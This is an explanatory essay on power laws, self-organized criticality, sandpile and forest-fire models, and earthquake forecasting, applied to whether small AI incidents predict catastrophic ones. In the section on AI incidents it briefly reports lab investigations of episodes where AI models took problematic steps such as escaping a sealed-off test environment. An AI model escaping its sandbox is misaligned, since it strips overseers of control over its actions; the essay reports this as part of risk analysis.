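# What small events reveal about large ones: self-organized criticality, bifurcation thresholds and AI incidents

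## Event sizes, power laws and thresholds

Disasters are rare, so people estimating the risk of one often have no past disasters to count. They do have smaller events, such as tremors, brief power cuts, small fires and near misses. Whether these help depends on how the particular system produces large events.

Take a system that has had a thousand small failures and no large one. What has anyone learned about the large one?

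The answer that assumes least comes from medicine, where researchers face the same problem whenever a drug trial finds no serious side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool such trials, gives the usual rule of thumb: if none of n patients had the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. This is because, if each patient has a chance p of the side effect, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So even if three in every thousand failures were large, a run of a thousand failures would still include no large ones about 5% of the time.

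That bound is weak. It applies per failure, not per year, and holds only if the failures are independent draws from a process that stays the same. The guide also cautions readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. Improving on 3/n requires using the sizes of the failures as well as their number.

### Sizes and tails

The size of an event is its recorded harm or extent, such as acres burned or customers cut off. Its frequency is how often events of that size occur, per year or per unit of use. The tail of a size distribution is the part with the large, rare events.

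Some quantities, such as human height, have a typical value and almost no tail. The physicist Mark Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest adult man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. City sizes have no typical value, and the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town.

A power law is the standard description of quantities without a typical size. The chance that an event has size x or more is

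P(x) = (x/m)^(−a),

where m is the smallest size at which the rule holds and a is the tail exponent. Multiply the size by ten and the chance drops by a factor of 10^a, wherever on the scale one starts. Newman shows that no other distribution has this property.

A power law's tail exponent describes the chance of exceeding a size x, but many papers, including Newman's, report the exponent of the probability density, which describes the chance of landing in a narrow band around x. The density exponent is larger by one. For wars, with size measured as battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries involved, Newman finds a density exponent of 1.80, so the tail exponent is 0.80. Mistaking a density exponent of 2 for a tail exponent would make events ten times larger seem a hundred times rarer, when they are in fact ten times rarer. For events 10,000 times the smallest size, the estimated chance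 would be too low by a factor of 10,000.

If the thousand failures have a tail exponent of 1, events ten times larger are ten times rarer. With size measured in multiples of the smallest failure, about a hundred should reach size 10, about ten should reach 100, and about one should reach 1,000. If a large failure is one that reaches size 10,000, about one failure in 10,000 is large. The expected number among a thousand is then 0.1, and the chance of having seen none so far is about 90%.

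An exponential distribution works differently: each extra unit of size cuts the chance by the same fraction. Choose the exponential that agrees with the power law at sizes 1 and 10, and the forecasts for a thousand failures look like this:

| Size at least | Expected number, power law with tail exponent 1 | Expected number, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00000001 |
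| 1,000 | 1 | about 10^(−108) |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | about 10^(−1108) |

The large failure is something to plan for under the power law, which has a heavy tail, but practically impossible under the exponential, which has a thin one. Marković and Gros (2013), in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, call a quantity heavy-tailed if extremely large values are more likely than under an exponential.

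In practice, a thousand well-measured sizes would be enough to distinguish these two curves, because they also differ between 1 and 10. At size 3, the power law gives 333 failures and the exponential about 600. Other distributions are much harder to rule out. Marković and Gros point out that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, can look like a power law over a limited range. Newman calculates that a quantity made by multiplying a hundred random factors together may look like a power law across more than four orders of magnitude, a wider range than many real data sets cover.

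### What a fitted power law is worth

Suppose the failures do follow a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, give the standard way to fit it. Stated for the tail exponent, the estimate is

a = n / Σ ln(x/m),

where the sum runs over all n events of size m or more. The standard error is about a/√n. With a thousand failures and a tail exponent of 1, that is 0.03, and an error of that size shifts the estimated frequency of a size-10,000 failure by about a third. In other words, a thousand smaller failures would pin down the frequency of the large one rather well, without anyone ever having seen a large one. This is extrapolation, the estimating of frequencies for events larger than those observed, and here it looks like a bargain.

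Clauset and colleagues stress that in most real data the power law holds only above some minimum size. A higher minimum leaves fewer events to fit, which makes the estimate less precise. If the minimum is 100 in the example, only ten of the thousand failures belong in the fit, and the other 990 don't help estimate the exponent, however carefully they were recorded. The standard error grows to about 0.3, and the estimate for the large failure could easily be off by a factor of four in either direction.

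A power law may also stop holding above some size. A forest fire can't grow larger than the forest, and Newman notes that such limits cut off the tail in real systems. Event sizes may also not follow a power law at all. Clauset and colleagues tested twenty-four data sets that other researchers had thought might follow one. They found the data consistent with a power law in some cases and ruled it out in others. They write that even a good fit shows only that the observations are consistent with a power law.

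### Control parameters and thresholds

So far we have assumed that the system stays the same as failures accumulate, but it often changes. A control parameter is a slowly changing condition that determines how a system behaves, such as the load on a power grid or the density of trees in a forest.

Newman uses a simple model of a forest. The land is a grid, and each square holds a tree with probability p, the control parameter. Lightning strikes a square at random and burns the tree there, along with every tree connected to it through neighboring squares. At p = 0.3 most trees stand alone or in small clumps, so fires stay small. At p = 0.9 nearly all the trees form one connected mass, and a single strike can burn almost the whole forest. The critical point is at p ≈ 0.593, where, on a very large grid, the average clump grows without limit, clumps of all sizes exist side by side, and their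 sizes follow a power law. More generally, a threshold is a value of the control parameter at which the system starts to behave differently.

Suppose a ranger records a thousand fires while p is 0.3 and fits a curve to them. The curve may describe those fires perfectly, but if the forest then thickens to p = 0.6, it will badly underestimate the size of later fires. More data at 0.3 would not have fixed the forecast, because the later fires come from a different distribution. The 3/n rule fails for the same reason.

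A ranger who kept recording fires as the forest thickened would see them get bigger, because the average clump of trees grows as p nears the critical value. Other thresholds come without such growth. At a fold, where a stable state disappears, a system may have no small failures before it collapses. Still other systems move to a critical point by themselves and stay near it, so their small and large events come from the same state. The standard model of these is a sandpile to which grains are added slowly.

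### When a small event is evidence

This all depends on what makes one event evidence about another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* describes a widely used rule that evidence supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of that support. It does not matter how improbable the evidence is in itself.

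In a record of a thousand failures, the absence of a large one had a probability of about 90% under the power law and practically 100% under the exponential. The ratio is 1.1 in favor of the exponential, which is very weak evidence. If the record contains a failure of size 100, the evidence is much stronger, because at least one such failure was almost certain under the power law but had a chance of one in a hundred million under the exponential. A single mid-sized failure therefore helps far more to distinguish the two distributions than the absence of large ones.

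However, small events cannot show whether a power law continues to large sizes. One that stops just short of 10,000 would produce almost exactly the same thousand failures as one that continues, including the one of size 100, but it would never produce the large failure. Only knowledge of the mechanism, or a record long enough to contain large events, can distinguish the two.

Thresholds raise the same difficulty. One hypothesis might be that the system will cross a threshold next year, and another that it never will. If small failures are equally frequent and equally large under both, the likelihood ratio is 1, and observing the failures does not change the odds, however numerous or alarming they are. If failures become more frequent as the threshold approaches, their count helps distinguish the two hypotheses.

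The number of small events, their size distribution, and fluctuations that are not failures are easy to confuse. The number can rise because people use the system more or report more failures. If use doubles and nothing else changes, large failures should also become twice as frequent, but the risk per hour of use stays the same. The size distribution can change while the number of events stays constant. If the tail exponent in the example drops from 1 to 0.75, the chance that a failure reaches size 10,000 rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Fluctuations can occur without any failures. For example, a power grid's frequency varies around its set value all day while every customer has electricity. Near some thresholds, such fluctuations grow or take longer to die away, so they may carry information even when no failures have been recorded.

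### Why AI incidents raise the question

An AI incident is a reported event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, though each database draws the line differently. Many small incidents are now on record. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites 362 documented incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Companies hold far larger records. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which AI models took problematic steps, such as escaping a sealed-off test environment. Most were not known to have caused harm in the real world, and some came from tests meant to provoke misbehavior.

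The only estimates for catastrophic AI incidents are judgments. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by late 2030 if governments and companies take no additional measures. People disagree about whether the many small incidents should change these estimates.

If small and large AI harms come from the same process, the frequency and sizes of the small ones help to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. But a catastrophe may instead happen when a slowly changing condition, such as the capability of AI systems, crosses a threshold. In that case, earlier small harms provide little or no evidence about it.

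Insurers have reason to hope for the first, since they price rare losses partly from common ones. Even so, they would need to track the size of losses as well as the number of incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, finds that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses appear to be rising, from a refund policy invented by an airline's chatbot in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit over tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. A handful of court cases is weak evidence about the largest losses, but if the pattern is real, someone who tracked only the incident rate would think the risk was shrinking.

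*Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the threshold answer bluntly. It argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. A warning shot is a limited AI-caused event that gives evidence of a much larger danger before that danger arrives, and the essay's answer to whether there will be any is "maybe".

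*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post from August 2026, observes that many people are waiting for more evidence before they support a halt to frontier AI development, partly because present harms look so unlike the ones its authors fear. Waiting does provide relevant evidence if small and large harms come from one process, because each year of incidents improves estimates of the large ones. But if a threshold separates them, people could wait until they reach it and still have learned only about small incidents.

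## Self-organized criticality and why its small events are informative

The strongest argument for learning about disasters from small events comes from systems that bring themselves to a critical point and stay near it. Physicists call this self-organized criticality. Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced the idea in 1987 with a simple computer model of a sandpile.

### The sandpile

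The pile is a grid of squares that hold grains. Grains drop onto random squares, one at a time. When a square reaches four grains, it topples, losing four grains and giving one to each neighbor. A neighbor may then reach four and topple too. Squares at the edge have fewer than four neighbors, so when they topple, some of their grains fall off the grid. The next grain drops only when every square is back below four. An avalanche is all the topplings that follow one grain, and its size is the number of topplings.

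In this example avalanche on a three-by-three grid, the center square held three grains, and a fourth has just landed on it.

| | New grain lands | Center topples | Top square topples | Right square topples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2 3 1 | 2 4 1 | 3 0 2 | 3 0 3 |
| Middle row | 1 4 3 | 2 0 4 | 2 1 4 | 2 2 0 |
| Bottom row | 0 2 1 | 0 3 1 | 0 3 1 | 0 3 2 |

The center's toppling raises the squares above it and to its right to four grains. Each of them topples and loses one grain over the edge. Every square is then below four, so the avalanche ends at size 3. If the square to the left of the center had started with three grains instead of one, it would also have toppled and made the top left corner topple, for a size of 5. The same grain sets off both avalanches, and their sizes differ only because of how close the surrounding squares were to toppling.

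Grains leave the pile only at the edge, and this creates a feedback. When most squares hold few grains, avalanches stop after a step or two, hardly anything reaches the edge, and the pile builds up. When most squares are nearly full, avalanches run a long way and carry many grains off. *Optimization by Self-Organized Criticality* describes the same feedback in terms of slope: a shallow slope gains grains until avalanches start, and a slope that is too steep collapses. (It adds that not all real sandpiles behave this way.)

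Marković and Gros explain where the pile settles by considering a sealed version, in which grains neither arrive nor leave. Toppling eventually stops if the density of grains is below a critical value, and continues forever if it is above. The open pile gains grains slowly when it is below that density and loses them quickly when it is above, so its density hovers around the critical value without anyone setting it.

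Avalanche sizes then roughly follow a power law. In *Bak-Tang-Wiesenfeld model for various topologies and ranges of interaction*, Szczepaniak and Malarz (2026) simulated piles on several kinds of grid, with different rules for which squares count as neighbors. The density exponent was about 1.21 in every case, so the tail exponent is about 0.21. This makes the tail very heavy, with avalanches above a given size only about 1.6 times as common as avalanches above ten times that size.

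### Forest fires and slow driving

In Newman's forest, a percolation model, fire sizes followed a power law only when the modeler set the tree density to about 0.593. *Complex Systems* (2011), a survey of the field, describes such tuned critical points as a poor explanation for power laws in nature, because natural systems are not normally tuned to them.

The forest-fire model does not need this tuning. Lightning burns connected trees just as in Newman's forest, but new trees keep growing on random empty squares. In *Forest fires and other examples of self-organized criticality*, Clar, Drossel and Schwabl (1996) simulate this by repeating three steps: strike one square, burn any trees connected to it, and try to plant trees on θ random squares.

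The average fire size follows from bookkeeping. In the long run as many trees burn as grow. If ρ is the share of squares with trees, a planting attempt succeeds with probability 1 − ρ and lightning finds a tree with probability ρ. The average fire must therefore burn

θ(1 − ρ)/ρ

trees. In the simulations by Clar and colleagues, ρ settled near 0.41 without anyone choosing it. With a thousand planting attempts between strikes, the average fire burns about 1,440 trees. Fire sizes roughly follow a power law with a density exponent of 1.15, or a tail exponent of 0.15.

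The model does need burning to be much faster than tree growth, and tree growth to be much more frequent than lightning strikes. If trees grew back during a fire, the fire could return to ground it had just cleared and keep going. Clar and colleagues describe a version without lightning in which the fire never goes out and forms spiral fronts of a characteristic size. If lightning struck too often, it would burn small clumps before they could join into large ones. The sandpile has a similar requirement, because grains arriving during an avalanche would merge it with the next one, leaving no separate events to count.

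Separated time scales are a much weaker requirement than a tuned density. Clar and colleagues point out that widely separated time scales are quite common in nature, whereas a system has a precisely critical density only by accident.

### The argument for extrapolation

Malamud and Turcotte (1999), in *Self-Organized Criticality Applied to Natural Hazards*, drew the practical conclusion. They argued that people can estimate how often severe events recur by extrapolating from small and medium ones, for example from magnitude-4 earthquakes to magnitude-7 ones. The argument rests on three premises:

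1. Large events are small events that did not stop.
2. The system stays near its critical point.
3. Between the sizes already observed and the sizes of interest, there is no physical cutoff and no new mechanism.

If all three premises are true, a single power law covers small and large events alike, and the tail exponent estimated from the small ones is enough to forecast how often large ones occur. But none of the premises is exactly true, even in the models that inspired the argument, so it matters how far each one is from true.

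### Do the premises hold?

Small and large avalanches in the sandpile start the same way and follow the same toppling rule, but they differ in more than duration. Because grains can leave only at the edge, a large avalanche topples the same squares repeatedly. *Sandpile avalanches in two dimensions are finite* (Bou-Rabee, 2026) divides an avalanche into waves, one for each time the starting square topples. No square topples more than once in a wave. Physicists can describe single waves well, but the sizes of successive waves are correlated, and simulations suggest that no single exponent describes the total number of topplings.

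Marković and Gros fit two density exponents to the sandpile, 1.15 for small avalanches and 1.31 for large ones, which give tail exponents of 0.15 and 0.31. Of 1,000 avalanches that have reached size 100, 500 should reach 10,000 under the small-avalanche exponent, but only 240 under the large-avalanche exponent. A twofold error is tolerable for many purposes, but the error grows with the range of extrapolation and exceeds a factor of four over four orders of magnitude.

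No one has proved that avalanche sizes in the two-dimensional pile follow a power law. Mathematicians did not even know whether one grain dropped on an infinite pile in its critical state always sets off a finite avalanche until Bou-Rabee proved in October 2026 that it does. The theorem still allows far more large avalanches than the power law that physicists predicted.

In the forest-fire model, there is more reason to doubt that large fires are just small ones that kept going. In *Critical Behaviour of the Drossel-Schwabl Forest Fire Model*, Grassberger simulated the model on grids of up to 65,536 squares on a side. The simulated forest is a patchwork, and most patches are either far too sparse for fire to spread or far denser than necessary. Grassberger proposes that medium-sized fires burn one patch each, while the largest spread from patch to patch. He found more of these very large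 fires than the power law for medium fires implies, and the excess grew as lightning became rarer. Extrapolating from medium fires would therefore underestimate how often the largest occur, a pattern the physicist Didier Sornette calls dragon-kings.

The patchwork also makes it hard to say what "near the critical point" means. Palmieri and Jensen (2020), in *The Forest Fire Model*, found that the overall density of trees wanders through a broad region around 0.4. The region stayed broad in every forest they could simulate when the number of planting attempts between strikes was 0.1% of the number of squares, as it was in most of their simulations. Other researchers have seen similar wandering in rainfall and brain activity. Pruessner and Jensen, in *Broken scaling in the Forest Fire Model*, call it an open question whether the model is truly critical.

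In reply, Palmieri and Jensen roughly estimate that the average density would reach 0.593 only with about 10^37 planting attempts between strikes, which is unrealistic, so an approximate power law over a realistic range of sizes may be good enough. That seems right for extrapolation. A forecaster needs the past record and the forecast period to cover the same mix of states, but doesn't need the system to be exactly at a critical point. A short record can miss part of that mix, for instance if it comes from years when the forest happened to be thin. *The Random Domino Automaton on the Bethe Lattice and Power-Law Cluster-Size Distributions* reports that some forest-fire models organize themselves into two or more alternative states. A record from one of these states need not describe the others.

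Changes in how the system builds up or releases its load disrupt the distribution of event sizes more. Marković and Gros note that if some grains vanish at every toppling, and not just at the edge, avalanches acquire a typical size that no longer depends on the size of the pile. The distribution then loses its long tail of large avalanches.

Suppressing small events can make large ones more likely. Malamud and Turcotte conclude from the models that letting small forest fires burn substantially reduces the risk of a large one. A fire service that puts out every small fire will therefore record less fire damage while the forest thickens, so a decline in small events is reassuring only if nobody has been suppressing them.

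Each of these power laws holds only up to a cutoff size. In the sandpile fit by Marković and Gros, the largest avalanches grow as the grid's side length to the power of 2.8, so doubling the side makes them about seven times larger. In the forest model, the cutoff depends on how many trees grow between lightning strikes. Clar and colleagues estimate that ten times as many planting attempts between strikes allow fires about 14 times as large. A forecaster has to infer the cutoff from the size of the grid or the frequency of lightning, because small events don't reveal it.

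Grassberger's simulations also show that extrapolation can fail even with excellent data. Earlier researchers could simulate millions of fires without measurement error, and their formula for how tree density changes as lightning becomes rarer fit all their simulations. When Grassberger simulated even rarer lightning, the density was higher than the formula predicted by as much as 100 standard deviations.

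### Frequencies, not dates

When the argument works, it gives a long-run frequency, such as one avalanche of at least a certain size per so many grains. It doesn't predict when the next large event will happen or how large an event that has just begun will become. *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* calls that final size random and impossible to predict.

The randomness in the sandpile comes from where each grain lands. The toppling rule involves no chance, so anyone who knew the number of grains on every square could work out the avalanche that a grain landing on a given square would cause, as in the table above. But a record of past avalanche sizes does not include those numbers.

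Watching an avalanche unfold doesn't help much either, because its size at any point before the cutoff doesn't reveal that it will be one of the big ones. With a tail exponent of 0.21, an avalanche that has reached size 10 has a 62% chance of reaching 100, and one that has reached 1,000 has the same chance of reaching 10,000.

### Power laws from other causes

Many processes other than self-organized criticality produce power laws, and Marković and Gros describe several that involve no critical point. A power law in the data is therefore not enough to show that a system is self-organized critical and that extrapolation is safe, although people sometimes argue that it is.

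Simple arithmetic can produce a power law. If a quantity y is sometimes close to zero, its reciprocal 1/y is sometimes very large, and under mild conditions 1/y has a power-law tail with exponent 1. "Rich get richer" growth, in which cities or citation counts grow in proportion to their current size, can also produce a power law. In a third process, called coherent noise, an outside stress hits every component at once, and those too weak to withstand it fail together, without a cascade. The sizes of these failures follow a power law over an intermediate range, and large failures have aftershocks.

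Any process that produces a power law and then stays the same allows extrapolation within the range where that law holds, whether or not the system is critical. The mechanism still matters because it determines what has to stay the same. For rich-get-richer growth, this is the growth rule. For coherent noise, it is the distribution of outside stresses, because large failures come from large stresses rather than from small failures that spread.

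### Highly optimized tolerance

For systems that people design, the most important alternative to self-organized criticality is highly optimized tolerance. Carlson and Doyle proposed it in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* and illustrated it with a forester who wants as many trees as possible to survive the next fire. The forester knows that sparks are common in one corner of the forest and rare elsewhere. Firebreaks stop fires but take up space that could hold trees. The best plan is to put many firebreaks where sparks are common, which makes small patches of trees, and few where sparks are rare, which leaves large ones.

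Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out the mathematics. Let q be the probability of a spark per unit area at some place, and s the area of the patch there. The expected loss to fire, per unit area, is qs. The cost of firebreaks per unit area is proportional to s^(−1/2), because a patch's perimeter grows only as the square root of its area. The sum of the two is smallest when

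s is proportional to q^(−2/3).

So a place where sparks are a thousand times rarer gets a patch a hundred times larger. Suppose the sparks are scattered around the corner in a two-dimensional bell curve. The chance that a spark lands somewhere with spark probability q or less is then proportional to q. Fires of size s or more start where q is below a threshold proportional to s^(−3/2), so fire sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5, even though the sparks don't follow a power law. Carlson and Doyle's own simulations gave an exponent of about 1, which Newman and colleagues suspect came from too few data points.

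*Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle's general theory must assume at least two power laws to derive another. This isn't much of a problem for the forest, where geometry relates perimeter to area by a power law. For a computer network or a factory, someone would have to show that the resources needed for protection also follow a power law.

Carlson and Doyle found that more than 90% of the designed forest's area could hold trees that survive the average fire, at densities where a random forest would burn almost completely. A small fire in the designed forest stops at a firebreak that the forester put there. A large fire burns a different patch, where the forester decided that protection wasn't worthwhile, so it is not a small fire that failed to stop. More generally, according to Marković and Gros, large events in self-organized criticality are chance fluctuations that grew,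 while in highly optimized tolerance they result from a design that accepts rare large losses to keep the common ones small.

The forester can still extrapolate from small fires to large ones as long as sparks keep landing where expected and the firebreaks hold, because fires of both sizes then lie on the same curve. If either condition changes, the forecast can fail badly.

Suppose one patch of forest is a hundred times larger than a small patch in the corner but gets a thousandth as many sparks per unit area. The large patch then burns one-tenth as often as the small one. If sparks become equally likely everywhere, it burns a hundred times as often because it has a hundred times the area. Its frequency relative to the small patch has risen a thousandfold, and nothing in the record of earlier fires indicated this would happen. Carlson and Doyle found that in a forest designed for a bell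 curve of sparks, switching to uniform sparks makes large fires more common than small ones. In a random forest, however, it makes no difference where the sparks land.

Flaws in the design have a similar effect. One tree growing in a firebreak lets fire through to the next patch, while one extra tree in a random forest barely changes the distribution of fire sizes. Carlson and Doyle see the same combination of robustness and fragility in power grids and computer networks. The networks cope well with swings in traffic or the loss of a router but are extremely sensitive to software bugs.

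The forester's reasoning creates another weak spot. The largest patches are where the forester believes sparks are rarest, and those places also have the fewest past sparks to check that belief against. If the forester is wrong about one of them, many years of small fires in the corner won't reveal the mistake.

Extrapolating from small events can also lead an observer to overestimate the risk of a disaster. Newman and colleagues considered a forester who cares more than proportionally about large losses and therefore builds extra firebreaks in the quiet areas. Small fires still follow the old power law, but large ones become much rarer than it predicts. In the most cautious design they tried, the power law held over only about 20% of the range of sizes, while the average yield fell only slightly, from 0.904 to 0.888.

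Real systems can mix design with self-organization. *Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response*, a study of wildfire suppression, notes that the tradeoff behind highly optimized tolerance may come from a company managing its timber or from plants adapting to a landscape that often burns. Carlson and Doyle suggest testing whether design is responsible for a system's behavior by making small rearrangements or replacing carefully arranged parts with more random ones. If the behavior changes radically, the system is probably optimized. A record of event sizes cannot replace this test, because optimized and self-organized systems can produce the same power law until something changes.

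## How well small earthquakes and fires have predicted large ones

Seismologists routinely extrapolate from magnitude-4 earthquakes to magnitude-7 ones, the example Malamud and Turcotte give. Scientists have now recorded enough large earthquakes and fires to check how well such extrapolation works.

### The Gutenberg-Richter law

In 1944 the seismologists Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter published the rule that hazard forecasts still use:

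log10 N = a − bM.

N is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude M or more in a region. The constant a reflects how active the region is. It is not the tail exponent, which had the same letter earlier. The constant b, usually close to 1, sets how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude rises.

If b is 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each additional unit of magnitude. A region with 100 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more would then have one of magnitude 7 or more every 10 years on average. The average interval would be 2.5 years if b were 0.8, and 40 years if b were 1.2.

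| Magnitude at least | Average wait, b = 0.8 | Average wait, b = 1 | Average wait, b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 days | 37 days | 58 days |
| 6 | 5 months | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| 7 | 2.5 years | 10 years | 40 years |
| 8 | 16 years | 100 years | 630 years |
| 9 | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |

An error of d in b multiplies the forecast by 10^(d × the distance in magnitude), so the same error matters much more at magnitude 9 than at magnitude 5. But b can be estimated quite precisely. Its standard error is about b/√n, or 0.1 after one year in this region, which would put the magnitude-7 forecast off by a factor of two. After ten years the standard error is 0.03, which would put the forecast off by about 25%. For a well-recorded region, the bigger worry is whether one straight line fits both small and large earthquakes.

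Magnitude is a logarithmic scale. Each unit corresponds to about 32 times more seismic moment, which is the area of the rupture times the average slip times the stiffness of the rock. The Gutenberg-Richter law is therefore a power law in seismic moment, with a tail exponent of two-thirds of b. A power law with a tail exponent below 1 has an infinite average, so the line must bend somewhere, or earthquakes would release infinite energy in the long run.

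### Fitting and testing a tail

Finding such a bend takes some care. The tail-exponent formula given earlier is a maximum-likelihood estimate, which picks the exponent that makes the recorded sizes most probable. Many older studies instead drew a straight line through a plot with logarithmic axes. Corral and González (2018), in *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited*, warn that this can give badly biased results.

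Records often miss small events, so the next step is to choose a lower cutoff. Clauset and colleagues fit a power law above every possible cutoff. For each fit, they measure the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance), and they keep the cutoff where this gap is smallest. To test the fit, they simulate many data sets from it and put each through the same procedure. If the simulated gaps are almost always smaller than the real one, they reject the power law.

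Corral and González found that this method sometimes rejects simulated data that follow a power law. It also can't handle a power law that stops at some upper size. They instead try every pair of lower and upper cutoffs, keep the pairs for which at least 20% of simulated data sets fit worse than the real one, and choose the pair that spans the widest range of sizes. They estimate the uncertainty in the cutoffs and the exponent by repeating this process on random resamples of the data.

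A power law can pass a goodness-of-fit test even when another distribution fits better. To compare it with a log-normal distribution, one can divide each event's size by the cutoff and take the logarithm. The standard deviation of these logarithms equals their average under a power law and is smaller than their average under a log-normal. This comparison shows only which of the two distributions fits better, and both may fit badly.

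Southern California's earthquakes from 1981 to 2010 fit a power law very well by these tests. Corral and González found that a single power law holds from magnitude 3.4 upward, across almost six orders of magnitude in seismic moment. Its density exponent is 1.655, so its tail exponent is 0.655, which corresponds to a b-value of about 0.98.

In the worldwide earthquake record from 1977 to 2017, the tail exponent is again 0.655 up to about magnitude 7.6, but about 1.1 above that. A magnitude-9 earthquake is therefore roughly nine times rarer than it would be if the 0.655 exponent held at all magnitudes. A single power law fitted to the whole record would still have passed the goodness-of-fit test, because the few largest earthquakes have so little effect on its result. Anyone interested in the largest events has to test the tail separately.

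Seismologists still disagree about whether the largest earthquakes are rarer than the pattern of smaller ones predicts. González, Corral and Serra (2026), in *The largest earthquakes recorded for over a century significantly depart*, extended the record back to the early twentieth century, roughly tripling the number of large earthquakes in the data, and found a statistically significant departure from that pattern. They cite a 2025 paper by Taroni that reached the opposite conclusion. If González, Corral and Serra are right, small earthquakes overstate how often the very largest ones occur, which is a safer error than understating it.

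### Characteristic earthquakes

According to the characteristic-earthquake hypothesis, which some seismologists hold, a fault has its own typical large earthquake, and extrapolating from the fault's small earthquakes underestimates how often it happens. *Testing Magnitude Distributions Near Faults in Modern PSHA Models* (Page and Milner, 2025) traces the idea to faults such as the San Andreas, where there have been few recent small earthquakes relative to the rate of large ones that geologists infer.

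*The Gutenberg-Richter or characteristic earthquake distribution, which is it?* (Wesnousky, 1994) combined earthquake records from 1944 to 1992 with geological evidence for five faults in southern California. Four of the faults, including the San Andreas, fit the characteristic model, and the fifth, the San Jacinto, fit Gutenberg-Richter. But Kagan (1996) noted in a comment on the paper that Wesnousky had compared a few decades of recorded earthquakes with a calculated return time for the large ones. The result therefore depends on that calculation being accurate and those decades being typical.

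Forecasts made in advance are a better test, and the characteristic model has done poorly on them. *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884–2011, R.I.P.* (Kagan, Jackson and Geller, 2012) reviews the best-known case, near Parkfield in California. In 1985 seismologists gave a 95% probability that another magnitude-6 earthquake would occur there before 1993. The next one came in 2004. The earthquakes recorded in the area from 1967 to 2005, including that one, fit the Gutenberg-Richter law, whereas the characteristic model implies more magnitude-6 earthquakes than that law does.

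According to a related model, a stretch of fault is due for a large earthquake if it has not had one for a long time. Forecasts based on this model around the Pacific did worse than forecasts that placed large earthquakes at random times. Kagan and colleagues also object that the model implies an area is safe after a large earthquake, when the probability of another goes up. In the standard clustering model, which Zhuang and Sornette (2026) describe in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, every earthquake likewise raises the rate of further ones for a while, and the magnitude of each new one is drawn independently from the Gutenberg-Richter distribution. A small earthquake therefore adds data for the long-run forecast and also raises the probability of more earthquakes soon, any of which could be large.

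The latest test also favors extrapolating from small earthquakes to large ones. *Testing characteristic magnitude distributions in modern PSHA models* (Page, Milner and Field, 2026) compared the 2023 US hazard model with 93 years of earthquakes in the western United States. In the regions where the model produces characteristic distributions, it predicts more large earthquakes than occurred. The paper also found no significant difference between the magnitude distributions near faults and those elsewhere. Ninety-three years is a short record for any one fault, but this is much less of a problem for regions containing many faults.

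Both sides may be partly right, since they often describe different things. *Asymptotic Behavior of a Model of Characteristic Earthquakes* treats the Gutenberg-Richter law as a property of whole regions, which can hold even if many single faults follow a power law only for their small earthquakes. In a modeling study covered by the magazine Eos, Cattania found that small faults can produce identical earthquakes at regular intervals, while large faults produce a wide range of sizes that follows a power law. Characteristic behavior would then be most likely on small faults, which are the least able to cause a disaster.

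### The Tohoku earthquake

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude-9 earthquake struck off the Tohoku coast of Japan. Official forecasters had divided the trench offshore into segments and assumed that each would break separately, producing earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 8 at most. They put the probability of a magnitude-7.5 earthquake off Miyagi, part of this coast, at 99% within 30 years (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012, *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*). Five segments broke at once and released about 150 times the energy of a magnitude-7.5 earthquake. The tsunami overtopped ten-meter sea walls, and more than 19,000 people died or went missing.

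The forecasters set their limit because no one had measured a magnitude-9 earthquake on that trench, and data from 1980 suggested that such earthquakes happen only where young seafloor slides quickly beneath another plate. Stein and colleagues attribute this pattern to chance in a short record, since magnitude-9 earthquakes happen less than once per decade worldwide and reliable measurements begin only around 1950. The 2004 Sumatra earthquake had already broken the pattern, with a magnitude of 9.3 where the theory predicted a maximum of about 8. There were also local warnings, including deposits from a huge tsunami in 869 and old stone tablets with instructions for villagers not to build below a certain height.

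*Tohoku earthquake* (Kagan and Jackson, 2011) uses the record from 1977 to 2010 for a 3,000-kilometer zone running from Japan to Kamchatka. The zone had about 12.5 earthquakes a year of magnitude 5.8 or more, with a tail exponent of 0.61 (a b-value of about 0.92). Extrapolating from that record would have predicted a magnitude-9 earthquake somewhere in the zone about every 70 years, or about every 330 years along the 620 kilometers off Tohoku if the rate is divided by length. The uncertainty in the exponent changes these intervals by a factor of about 1.5 either way.

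So moderate earthquakes could be used to estimate how often magnitude 9 earthquakes occur if the line continued that far, but the data on them could not confirm this. Kagan and Jackson fitted a distribution with a bend and estimated that the bend was at magnitude 8.2 or higher, though the data were also consistent with no bend. Even this lower limit was well above the official maximum of about 7.7.

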